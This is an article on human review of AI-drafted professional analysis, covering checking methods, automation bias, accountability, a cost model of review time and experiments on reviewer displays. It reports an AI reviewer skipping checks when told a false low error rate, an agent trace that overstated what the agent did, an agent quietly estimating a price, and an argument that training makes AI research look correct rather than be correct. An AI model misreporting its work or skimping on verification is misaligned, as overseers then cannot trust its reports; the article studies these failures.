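# Human review of AI analysis: how its design shifts experts from doing the work to checking it, and who answers for the result

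## What a reviewer of AI analysis does, and what it means to answer for the result

In human review of AI analysis, a qualified person checks an AI system's work before anyone relies on it. The system drafts an audit test, a diagnosis or a legal brief, and the professional who used to do that analysis reads the draft, corrects it and signs. People usually call this keeping a "human in the loop". The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, defines the human in the loop in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) as anyone who directs, authorises or reviews a system's actions or outputs while it runs. That is broad enough to cover both an afternoon's careful reading and a single click. Wilson, Swana and colleagues complain in *Humanwashing* (2026) that the phrase implies safety while few people examine what the oversight involves. OJ Laos of the accounting firm Armanino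 made a similar criticism in Accounting Today's *AI in accounting*, comparing the term to calling something "all natural".

### Five ways to check one list

Suppose an auditor wants to know which of a company's 40 contracts contain leases, because accounting rules put most leases on the balance sheet. A model reads all 40 and lists 12, with a quoted clause for each. The list has three mistakes that the auditor does not know about. One contract on it uses the word "lease" but is really an agreement for cleaning services. Two contracts missing from it are leases under another name: one, say, gives the company sole use of a particular warehouse and calls the arrangement "storage". (The numbers are hypothetical, though the FRC uses a lease-finding tool of this kind as an example.)

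The most thorough check is re-performance, in which the auditor reads the 40 contracts herself, ideally before she looks at the model's list, and compares her results with the model's. If she reads well, she should find all three mistakes. But she has then repeated the whole job, so the model has saved her no time. A quicker variant, which the FRC also mentions, is to form an independent view of only part of the output.

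More often she will open the 12 quoted clauses and check whether each one appears in the contract and amounts to a lease. This check is quick, and it catches the cleaning contract and any invented quotation. It cannot catch the warehouse contract, because she never opens it. Citations lead only to what the model found, and the other 28 contracts have none.

She may instead ask whether the result looks right, for example whether a business of this size usually has about a dozen leases, or whether last year's file included a warehouse that is missing from this one. This check takes almost no effort and sometimes turns up an omission, provided the reviewer knows something that is not in the output. But a list of 12 leases will look right to nearly anyone, even if the true number is 13.

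A sample's usefulness depends largely on where she draws it. A sample of the 12 listed contracts can't reveal an omission. If she reads 7 of the 28 unlisted ones, chosen at random, the chance that she sees neither missed lease is (21/28) × (20/27), or 56%. If she reads 14, the chance falls to 24%. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often a system errs over thousands of documents, but it can't reliably show that the system handled any particular document correctly.

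Or the system may show her only the contracts it has low confidence in. A cash-flow tool at Armanino sorts tens of thousands of transactions and gives each a confidence score, and staff check those with low scores most closely. Escalating only low-confidence cases saves a lot of reading, but mistakes made with high confidence go unreviewed. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, therefore recommends that people also review a sample of the unflagged cases to estimate how many the system should have flagged. The threshold can also change over time. Botkeeper, a bookkeeping software company, told Accounting Today that its staff once reviewed every recommendation its AI made, later only those with less than 99% confidence, and eventually none.

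Omissions are also hard to catch because a narrow question limits what anyone looks for. For example, a contract may oblige the company to restore a site when it leaves. This obligation is not a lease, but it may need an entry in the accounts. The FRC warns that an auditor could mistake the list of leases for a full summary of the contracts and never search for such obligations. An auditor who re-performs the work but reads only for leases would miss them too.

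*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) measured this effect in models using 64 written radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, immediately dangerous finding, such as air trapped under pressure in the chest. When told to report all significant findings, four models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When told to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. These rates will not carry over to every system, since GPT-4o is an old model and one flagship among the seven models in the wider study largely resisted the effect. People behave similarly. Shin cites a study in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether the patient had melanoma. Adding a separate AI critic with open-ended instructions looks promising as a remedy. In a test of 24 cases,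 it recovered every finding that the first model had left out.

### Checkpoints, traces and checkable formats

The system's design strongly affects how much of this checking a reviewer can do in the time she has. Designers have three main tools. A checkpoint is a defined point at which the system stops or reports so that a person can review, authorise or redirect it (the FRC calls this a "control point"). A trace is the record of steps, sources and reasons that the system shows its reviewer. A checkable format is a layout that lets her test each claim quickly, for example with links to source passages or, in a spreadsheet, live formulas.

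Each could help with the leases. Suppose the software that converts scanned contracts to text drops the annexes from six of them. The final list would look normal, but a checkpoint after the conversion step, with a page count for each contract, would reveal the missing pages. A trace might show that the model had searched only for "lease" and "rent", so the auditor would know that it could have missed a storage agreement. The format could have 40 rows instead of 12, with a verdict and a reason for every contract, including the 28 that the model would otherwise leave out. Confirming a "no" would still mean reading the contract, but an experienced auditor would question a row that reads "storage agreement, sole use of unit 4, no lease".

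None of these features is a check in itself. Jarmak distinguishes an explanation, which describes why an output might be right, from an interface that gives the reviewer a practical way to discover that it is wrong. A feature helps her review if it lets her check something that was previously impossible or impractical to check. A long, articulate account of the model's reasoning may give her more to read without letting her check anything new.

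Checkpoints also change what the reviewer does. The FRC uses "review" for checking final outputs and "oversight" for examining intermediate ones, authorising the system's next action or choosing it. Reviewing the final output is simpler and checks what people will use, but by then an early fault may have spread through all the later work. Overseeing intermediate steps can stop the fault while it is still easy to fix and before the system does something irreversible.

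Overseeing an AI's analysis step by step also has drawbacks. Sound steps can still produce a poor answer, so approving each step is not the same as approving the result. The overseer can also introduce errors by misdirecting the system at a checkpoint she does not understand.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the radiologist who corrects one AI-drafted report from the designers who monitor a system's performance over many cases and the compliance officers who enforce the rules. Like the radiologist, a reviewer checks an individual case before any error causes harm.

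### When the junior is a model

Professions worked out how to review delegated work long before AI. An audit partner signs an opinion that rests largely on other people's work, without redoing it. *AS 1201*, the supervision standard of the US board that oversees company auditors (the PCAOB), requires supervisors to evaluate whether the team performed and documented the work, whether the procedures achieved their objectives and whether the results support the conclusions. How closely they look depends on factors including the risk of a material misstatement and the knowledge, skill and ability of the person who did the work. The partner must personally review enough documentation to judge the significant decisions. Help from other supervisors does not reduce the partner's responsibility. Team members must also bring significant disagreements and concerns to someone who can act on them.

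Several firms say they apply the same routine to AI. At RSM, according to Accounting Today, the person who used the tool reviews its recommendations first, then a senior on the project, then a manager, director or partner. This seems sensible but incomplete. The questions a supervisor asks about a trainee's file also work for a model's lease list, and in one respect the model is easier to supervise, because a firm can test it on hundreds of contracts with known answers before using it on a client's.

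The comparison with trainees is weaker when it comes to volume, because trainees work at roughly the speed of the people who check them, while AI can produce work faster than people can review it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) describes this problem in scientific peer review, where authors can now produce manuscripts at machine speed but evaluation still depends on expert time, and reviewers cannot realistically reconstruct every AI-assisted analysis. Jarmak cites a press report that AI agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 proposed code changes a week, all subject to human review, and points out that this number doesn't measure how thorough the review is. When someone skips the review, somebody else usually has to do the work. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI use that left recipients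 to verify or redo what senders had not checked.

A model's mistakes also tend to be written as confidently as the rest of its output, whereas a trainee who is out of their depth often leaves a gap in the file or a hesitant note. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes AI errors as plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams that mix people and AI, argues that organisations adopt AI to relieve their most skilled people, yet finding fluent errors takes those same people's skills. It adds that polished work attracts less scrutiny when it needs more. These claims are argued rather than measured, but they fit what the accountants report.

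A partner also gets to know a trainee and can supervise less closely as the trainee improves. Relaxing supervision is riskier with a model. Jarmak cautions that a good record covers only the type of action and the version of the system it was based on.

The last difference is that no person works under the reviewer. The partner can ask the junior why the warehouse is missing. The junior was supposed to mention any doubts, and could lose their job. A model will generate an answer to the same question, but it has no professional duty to volunteer doubts and cannot be meaningfully penalized. Someone else therefore has to take on some of the responsibility that a firm used to spread over two or three people, and the reviewer is the most likely candidate.

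### Automation bias and rubber-stamping

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) traces the term to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds that are easy to confuse, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises. A reviewer makes an error of commission by acting on the machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission by overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm. For example, an auditor who accepts the cleaning contract as a lease has made an error of commission. If she never thinks to look for the warehouse, she has made an error of omission.

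Consistently accurate systems can make the bias worse. Research reviewed by Lyell and Coiera, which *What is Human in Judgment?* cites, found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the size of the effect appears to depend on the task, the interface and accountability.

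Rubber-stamping is approving an output without a check that could have led to its rejection. It differs from automation bias, where a reviewer may be trying hard and still rely on the machine. Reviewers may rubber-stamp because they are bored, lack time or know that a refusal would make no difference. David Wood, an accounting professor, told Accounting Today that people whose work has become routine "just click and click and click and click and don't think".

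Human review sometimes fails because of the software. Jarmak built a queue to hold decisions that an AI agent could not make without human approval, then audited it and found that some scripts kept running when a required component was missing. A reviewer could have read every item in that queue carefully and still controlled very little. Paperwork doesn't guarantee control either. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "oversight theatre" for agendas and inspection schedules that satisfy a regulator's checklist without changing what the system does.

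### Control, explanation and penalty

The person or firm accountable for a result must explain it and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Academics usually start from a 2007 definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, which *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) quotes. Bovens describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an auditor, the forum might be a regulator or a court. *LAAF* (2026), a recent framework for AI applications, builds on Bovens and treats the standards the forum judges by as a separate element.

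This definition works well when the actor clearly did the thing in question. With AI analysis that is often in doubt, so it helps to ask separately whether the reviewer had real control, whether she can explain the result, and whether she bears the penalty. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, similarly distinguish responsibility, answerability and sanctionability.

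Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most exact account of control in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. An effective overseer needs the causal power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation to see when to act, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. The first three together, they argue, are enough to make someone morally responsible. They add that "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, do not count. An auditor lacks the knowledge if she receives the lease list without the contracts, and she lacks the power if her objection would not keep the figures out of the accounts.

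In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) argues that a reviewer has to understand a judgement, endorse it and be able to defend it. A record of how the judgement was produced can show where it originated, but not whether the reviewer meets these conditions. Ye's example is the machine-learning conference ICML, which in 2026 used hidden prompts to catch peer reviewers who had broken its strict rule against AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. Catching reviewers this way does not establish whether they could have defended what they wrote.

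Giving sincere reasons is also not enough to answer for a result. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a human-resources employee who scores job applicants with software that does not suit the post. She was poorly trained and has little time, and her managers encourage her to use the tool. Even if she gives her reasons truthfully, they will not satisfy anyone, because she does not know what the software is unfit for.

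Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that there is no accountability without a penalty. But the person penalized may have had no control and no explanation to offer. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies it to disasters such as Chernobyl, where the plant's operators took much of the blame for the failure of a larger system. Punishing the employee in Loi and Spielkamp's example would misplace blame in the same way on a smaller scale, and the next applicant would face the same software. Jarmak sees two coherent remedies when a person's responsibility exceeds their control. One is to give that person the authority, access, tools and time to intervene, and the other is to make someone who already has them responsible.

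## Theory: when checking an analysis costs less than redoing it

If a reviewer needs time to check, how much time is enough? Too little lets errors out under her signature, and with too much she might as well have done the analysis herself. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out the balance with a short mathematical model that measures everything in minutes. (The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who tried shaving with two razors at once. He saved 44 seconds and lost two minutes bandaging his throat.)

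### How long to check

An AI drafts an analysis that contains an error with probability q. A reviewer takes κ (kappa) minutes on average to find an error if there is one. Lijo borrows a rule from search theory, under which a reviewer who looks steadily, with no idea where the error is, finds it within V minutes with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). If κ is 5, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen, so each extra minute adds less to the chance than the one before. An error the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. A missed error wastes c minutes, which is more than R, and often the time is somebody else's.

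Once the draft arrives, the expected cost of checking, repairs and escaped errors is

V + q × [(1 − e^(−V/κ)) × R + e^(−V/κ) × c].

Another minute of checking adds one minute to this total. It also gives her a chance to turn an error that would cost c into one that costs only R. The probability that the draft contains an error she has not yet found is q × e^(−V/κ), she would find it at a rate of 1/κ per minute, and finding it saves c − R. She should therefore carry on until the expected saving falls to one minute:

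q × e^(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ = 1.

Solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

The quantity q† ("q-dagger") is a break-even error rate. If the AI errs less often than this, even the first minute of checking isn't worth spending, so the best checking time is zero.

Rearranging the same equation gives q × e^(−V*/κ) = q†, where the left-hand side is the probability that a draft had an error and the reviewer missed it. So a reviewer who checks for the best length of time lets errors through at the rate q†, whether the AI errs in 30% of drafts or 3%. She checks for longer when the AI errs more often, but always stops when a remaining error has become too unlikely to justify another minute.

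In Lijo's example κ is 5, R is 10 and c is 600, meaning that an escaped error takes ten hours to unwind. The break-even rate is then 5/590, or about 0.85%, and the formulas give these results:

| Drafts with an error (q) | Best checking time | Escaped errors | Expected cost of checking, repairs and escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% | 25.8 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
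| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 0.85% | 11.6 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 5.9 minutes |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 3.0 minutes |

Until the AI is good enough to use without checking, then, improving it speeds up the work but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. If people use the time they save to produce more drafts, more errors get past review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) warns of a similar effect at agencies that review applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

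### When to do the work unaided

The reviewer could also ignore the AI and do the task herself in H minutes. With the AI, she spends P minutes specifying the task and L minutes waiting, then checks and sometimes repairs the draft. Doing the work herself is quicker if

P + L + V + q × (1 − e^(−V/κ)) × R > H.

Even a perfect AI can't bring her time below P + L + V, so the time she spends checking limits the possible speedup. Lijo puts that limit at about a 3.6-fold speedup for GPT-5, based on the timings in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks.

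In the example above, using the AI is much faster than spending 90 minutes on the brief by hand, because checking and repairs take about 13 minutes at a 10% error rate. The advantage shrinks when errors are hard to find. Suppose κ is 40 minutes, because a mistake could be anywhere in a stack of contracts, and 30% of drafts contain one. The best check then lasts 59 minutes. Specifying and waiting add 10 minutes and repairs add about 2, for a total of 72 minutes, which is still less than the 90 needed by hand.

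But the break-even rate has risen to 6.8%, so escaped errors add an average of 41 minutes per draft, for a total of about 112. If 3% of her own unaided briefs contain an error, doing the work herself takes 108 minutes, made up of 90 minutes of work and an average of 18 for errors. Using the AI therefore saves her 18 minutes of work per draft, but the additional errors take up slightly more time than that later.

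People will disagree about how much harm a missed error does, so Lijo suggests reporting the level of harm at which the decision changes. Here the AI saves 18 minutes per brief but lets through 3.8 extra errors per hundred briefs, so with this amount of checking it is worth using only if a missed error does less harm than losing about 480 minutes of work.

### A cheaper check or a better AI

Suppose a firm can either halve the AI's error rate or halve the time it takes to find an error, perhaps by linking every claim to its source. At a 10% error rate and Lijo's other values, halving the error rate cuts the best checking time from 12.3 to 8.9 minutes and leaves escaped errors at 0.85%. Halving κ cuts it to 7.9 minutes and also halves escaped errors, to 0.42%. The cheaper check is better on both counts. (For an AI that errs in less than about 2.3% of drafts, making checks slightly cheaper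 lengthens the review, because more checking becomes worthwhile. The total cost still falls.)

This is the best theoretical argument for checkable formats, but it covers only the errors that a format helps someone find. Links to the 12 quoted clauses, for example, would not help a reviewer notice the missing warehouse. Lijo's formula assumes that the reviewer will find any error if she looks for long enough. If her check cannot find one error in five, the lowest achievable escape rate is q† plus a fifth of q, which is 2.85% when the AI errs in 10% of drafts and 1.85% when it errs in 5%. A more accurate AI then does leave fewer errors in the finished work. The result that quality stays flat therefore applies only to checks that can find every error, which many checks cannot do.

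Lijo has not tested the prediction that making analyses easier to check reduces the number of errors that get past review. In an experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a clearer display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, which gives some reason for caution about the prediction.

### When checking can stop

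An error rate below q† justifies not checking, but establishing that the rate is that low takes a lot of checking. If the true rate is q, the probability that k audited drafts in a row are clean is (1 − q)^k. To rule out a rate of q† or higher with 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5% when q equals q†. This requires about 3/q† clean drafts in a row, or 352 in the example.

Even an AI with half the break-even error rate would pass this test of 352 audits without a failure only 22% of the time, and after a failure the firm needs a larger sample. The audits also have to be more thorough than an ordinary review, since the 12-minute check in the example misses about one error in twelve. The result applies only to the kind of task the firm audited and, as Jarmak cautions about any good record, to the version of the system that produced it.

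A firm with such a record can explain why it stopped checking. But the person who signs the next brief still knows nothing about that brief, so she lacks the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. If the brief is wrong, whoever decided to stop checking is better placed to answer for it than she is.

### Trusting the AI too much

So far the reviewer has known the true error rate. Suppose she believes it is 1% when it is really 10%. She checks each draft for 50 seconds instead of 12 minutes and misses errors in about 8.5% of drafts. She appears to save time, but the total time per draft is 33.5 minutes higher once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake, believing the error rate is ten times higher than it is, wastes only about 7 minutes per draft.

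She may be slow to learn from experience that her estimate is wrong. In 100 drafts she would find one or two errors and miss another eight or nine. She could easily take the few she found as confirmation that the AI errs about 1% of the time.

Lijo tested this on AI reviewers. A Claude model, Sonnet 5.5, checked one-page briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. Lijo had planted a wrong figure in some of the briefs. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Under its prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine lines was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

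In 40 of the reviews, the prompt gave the error rate as 3% when it was 30%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of them, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer always made at least one lookup, and no brief went out with a wrong figure. By the time values in the prompt, the false error rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer called the 3% rate unverified but still made no lookups.

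This is good evidence that instructions can make an AI reviewer careless, but it does not show how people behave. The reviewer had the costs in its prompt and mostly did the arithmetic. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of its reviews, rather than the graded effort the formula recommends. A person rarely knows these costs and gets tired. The test also did not show whether escaped errors stay flat as an AI improves, because nine lookups caught every planted error.

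The AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it opened a line that exposed it, and missed it only when it opened no such line. People can miss a problem even while looking at it, particularly when problems are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that started this line of research, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on this effect. They report that it comes mainly from people demanding more evidence before they say that a target is present, and that earlier studies found similar patterns in professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners. These are visual searches, and reading a legal brief may be different,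 but an accurate AI also makes errors rare.

### Testing the assumptions

Lijo assumes at most one error per draft, while the lease list had three. The same formula still works, with q as the average number of errors per draft, if a reviewer finds each error independently of the others and the errors' costs can be summed. The formula fails when errors interact, for instance when a wrong assumption on page two makes every later figure wrong.

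The exponential rule matters more. It implies that a reviewer who has found nothing after ten minutes is as likely to find an existing error in the next minute as she was in the first. In practice she may spot obvious errors at once and then slow down, or need time to understand the document before she finds anything. When Lijo tried curves of both kinds, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate varied as the AI changed. Over-trust made the work both faster and worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and in the other it made it neither slower nor better. That result holds for any detection curve, so it is the safest one to rely on.

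The weakest assumption may be that κ stays the same as the AI improves. The errors that disappear may mainly be the ones that are easy to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback optimises AI-generated research to look correct to human judges, which could make the remaining errors harder to spot. A better AI can then lead to worse finished work, even if the reviewer always spends the best checking time. If an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 3% while κ doubles from 5 to 10 minutes, the best checking time falls from 12.3 to 5.7 minutes, but escaped errors double from 0.85% to 1.7%.

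### Who pays for an escaped error

Lijo's ideal reviewer counts every minute lost to an escaped error, including other people's minutes, but real reviewers may not. If a reviewer personally loses only a tenth of the 600 minutes, her own break-even rate is 5/50, or 10%. She then has no selfish reason to check an AI that errs in 10% of drafts.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. A worker can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it unchecked, and she chooses what suits her rather than her employer. Small differences in skill can abruptly change her choice. A more capable AI can lower the quality of the work by tempting people who are bad at checking to delegate tasks they used to do well. To show how real data could fit the model, the paper uses one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays. The clinician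 got every diagnosis right in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, while taking about a third less time. One clinician's results can't validate the model, but they show the kind of drop in quality that worries Huang and colleagues.

Paying people to check AI work carefully gets more expensive as the AI improves. With κ at 5 and R at 10, a reviewer will check an AI that errs in 10% of drafts only if she loses more than 60 minutes for each error that escapes. At a 1% error rate the threshold is 510 minutes, and at 0.1% it is 5,010. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call a version of this problem the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows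 without limit as the AI approaches perfection.

Employers can reward checking itself where they can observe it. In the model of Huang and colleagues, this makes workers more likely to check what they delegate. But it is hard to tell a real check from a mere click. Without an arrangement like this, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that unchecked use of AI will spread, because the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it.

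### When checking takes as much skill as doing

All of this assumes that the reviewer can find the errors. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised the classic doubt about this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses operators in automated industrial plants. She pointed out that companies install a control system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working, which she called "an impossible task". The computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, so the operator can't follow its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the company automated the decisions because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear what the operator should judge them by.

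She also argues that people build up working knowledge of a process by using that knowledge and seeing the results, and lose it when they stop. She reports a concern that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which later generations would never acquire. The most successful systems, which rarely need a person, might therefore need the most spending on training. She also doubts that making operators keep a log would force them to pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

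Part of this does not apply to a professional reading a document, since an auditor can work through the contracts at her own speed. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026) offers a modern version that does not depend on speed. It distinguishes bounded checks in mathematics, which are local and take little effort, from unbounded ones. A student who could never have solved an equation can still substitute the answer back in and see whether it balances, but she has no such test for whether an exponential curve was the right model for a population. To judge that, she needs roughly the competence to have built the model herself, and perhaps more, since Osano thinks a plausible error is harder to catch than to avoid. On this account, AI is most useful for the open-ended work that has no bounded check.

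Checking such work can still take less time than doing it. An audit partner can review in an afternoon what took a team weeks, because she has the skill to have done it herself. In Lijo's terms, competence lowers κ. Bainbridge's argument is therefore mainly about who is fit to review. It also applies to how long review takes when the only way to test an answer is to retrace the work, as with the 28 unlisted contracts.

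Over time the two problems merge, because κ rises if reviewers lose their skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises this worry as "oversight degrades the overseer". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also treats the loss of skill and the move from producing to verifying as one question.

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, show how this can happen without anyone being complacent. In their model, an automated tool helps people check, and an organisation decides how much practice to pay for. People and tool together detect 99.3% of errors with the most informative tool, against 86.8% with the least informative. But extra human skill adds less when a better tool is working, so the organisation with the most informative tool stops paying for routine practice. When the tool first fails, that organisation's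 staff detect 21.5% of errors, against 75.0% at the organisation with the least informative tool. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements, but they suggest that a firm should test its reviewers without the tool as well as with it.

Keeping experts skilled could use up much of the time that AI saves. *The Institutional Window* (2026) describes a "reliability paradox", which it credits to Singh and colleagues. The paradox rests on the assumption that people learn only from cases where the AI fails, and forget when they are not engaged. If learning and forgetting happen at equal rates, an AI that fails in 10% of cases requires people to work 91% of cases themselves to maintain their skill, and one that fails in 1% requires 99%. I find it too pessimistic to assume, as a general rule, that people learn only from failures, since a trainee learns plenty from cases that go well.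 The paradox is weaker if checking correct output also teaches something, but it disappears only if that teaches as much as diagnosing a failure.

### Restructuring the output

The most promising reply is that checking often takes a lot of effort because of how the work is presented. Bainbridge herself made a version of this argument when she wrote that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

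Ma (2026) develops the idea for scientific papers in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*. An author has a network of claims, evidence and assumptions in mind but presents it as prose, so every reviewer has to reconstruct the network before checking it. Ma proposes publishing the network alongside the paper as a "blueprint" that explicitly links each claim to its support. A reviewer can open one claim, test its support and attach an objection, while a colleague checks another part. The author does the extra work once, and every later reader benefits.

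The inspiration comes from Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. Mathematicians break a long proof into small statements, and Lean either accepts or rejects the proof of each one. A machine can then do a check that used to need an expert, which is strong evidence that some checks take a lot of work only because of their format. Ma acknowledges that most research has no equivalent test. A blueprint can hide the hardest step inside one vague box, and an AI can generate a plausible blueprint as easily as plausible prose. No one has yet tested whether blueprints save reviewers any time.

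The same limits apply to the auditor's leases. The 40-row table would replace a vague worry about omissions with 28 specific claims that she can question individually, but it would have no row for the obligation to restore a site.

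## Experiments on what the reviewer is shown

Researchers have tried many ways of presenting an AI's answer to a reviewer who must accept or reject it. Most early experiments added an explanation, such as a list of the factors that most influenced the AI, often with disappointing results. For example, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, tested several kinds of explanation in a game and in a simulated radiology task. The explanations helped people finish sooner but did not reduce their over-reliance on the system, and sometimes increased it.

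### Explanations that make checking easier

One possible reason for these failures is that the explanations did not make the AI's answer easier to check. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with mazes in five studies with 731 participants. Participants had to identify the real exit out of four, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an answer. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

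The highlighted route made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions in the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), but made no clear difference in smaller ones. The same route written as a list of directions helped no more than having no explanation. When the researchers turned the line blue wherever it continued beyond a wall, the 15 people who saw it accepted no wrong answers. People also relied less on the AI when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. They seem to have weighed the effort of checking against the reward, roughly as Lijo's model of checking time assumes.

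Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, propose that an explanation improves someone's decision only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer, and that it need not describe how the AI reached that answer. They looked at 29 decision tasks from earlier experiments. In five of them the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score were enough without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves when the results were already known.

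The same format can pass this test for one question and fail it for another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can accept the answer at once. If it labels a film review positive and highlights several phrases of praise, the reader still has to read the rest, because the critic may go on to call the film terrible. A correct answer can also come with a bad explanation, and a reviewer who spots the flaw may reject the answer or will have to solve the problem from scratch.

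### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

Most professional analysis is closer to the film review than to the maze, and its mistakes are rarely as obvious as a line drawn through a wall. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reports three Microsoft Research studies of how well people find such mistakes. The agent in these studies, Magentic-UI, browses websites and runs code for its user, and produces a trace of written steps, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents.

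In the opening study, people had the full trace and ran three tasks at once. The participant and the agent together got one of nine completed attempts wrong when putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, and five of ten when listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site. They did worst at working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, getting ten of twelve attempts wrong.

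In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The trace was also sometimes wrong about what the agent had done. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added and the participant believed it, but the basket contained only two. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official aquarium website and decided to trust it anyway. The agent's errors partly caused these results, so they don't measure review alone, but they show that people can miss a mistake that matters even with a full record in front of them.

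Most participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers next tried three summaries of it. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display explained the answer in prose, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. For each display, participants judged two wrong answers and one correct one, and could always open the full trace.

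| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers recognised | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who missed an error most often justified their decision by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done much the same. The flowchart may have encouraged this, because it showed a sensible plan without showing how well the agent had carried out each step.

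The specification did best, but people took about a third longer with it. They also went back to the full trace eight times, against four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations, so the specification saved less reading than intended. The comparison is rough, since each display came with different questions and the gap between the flowchart and the specification is only six judgements out of 23. Participants' own impressions were no more reliable. On average, they ranked the full trace first for helping them check an answer, although people using it in the opening study had missed so much.

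The final study compared the full trace with a new display that combined the trace with a specification. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the outcome was unknown and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Icons linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged two correct and two wrong answers with each display, and had about five minutes for each answer.

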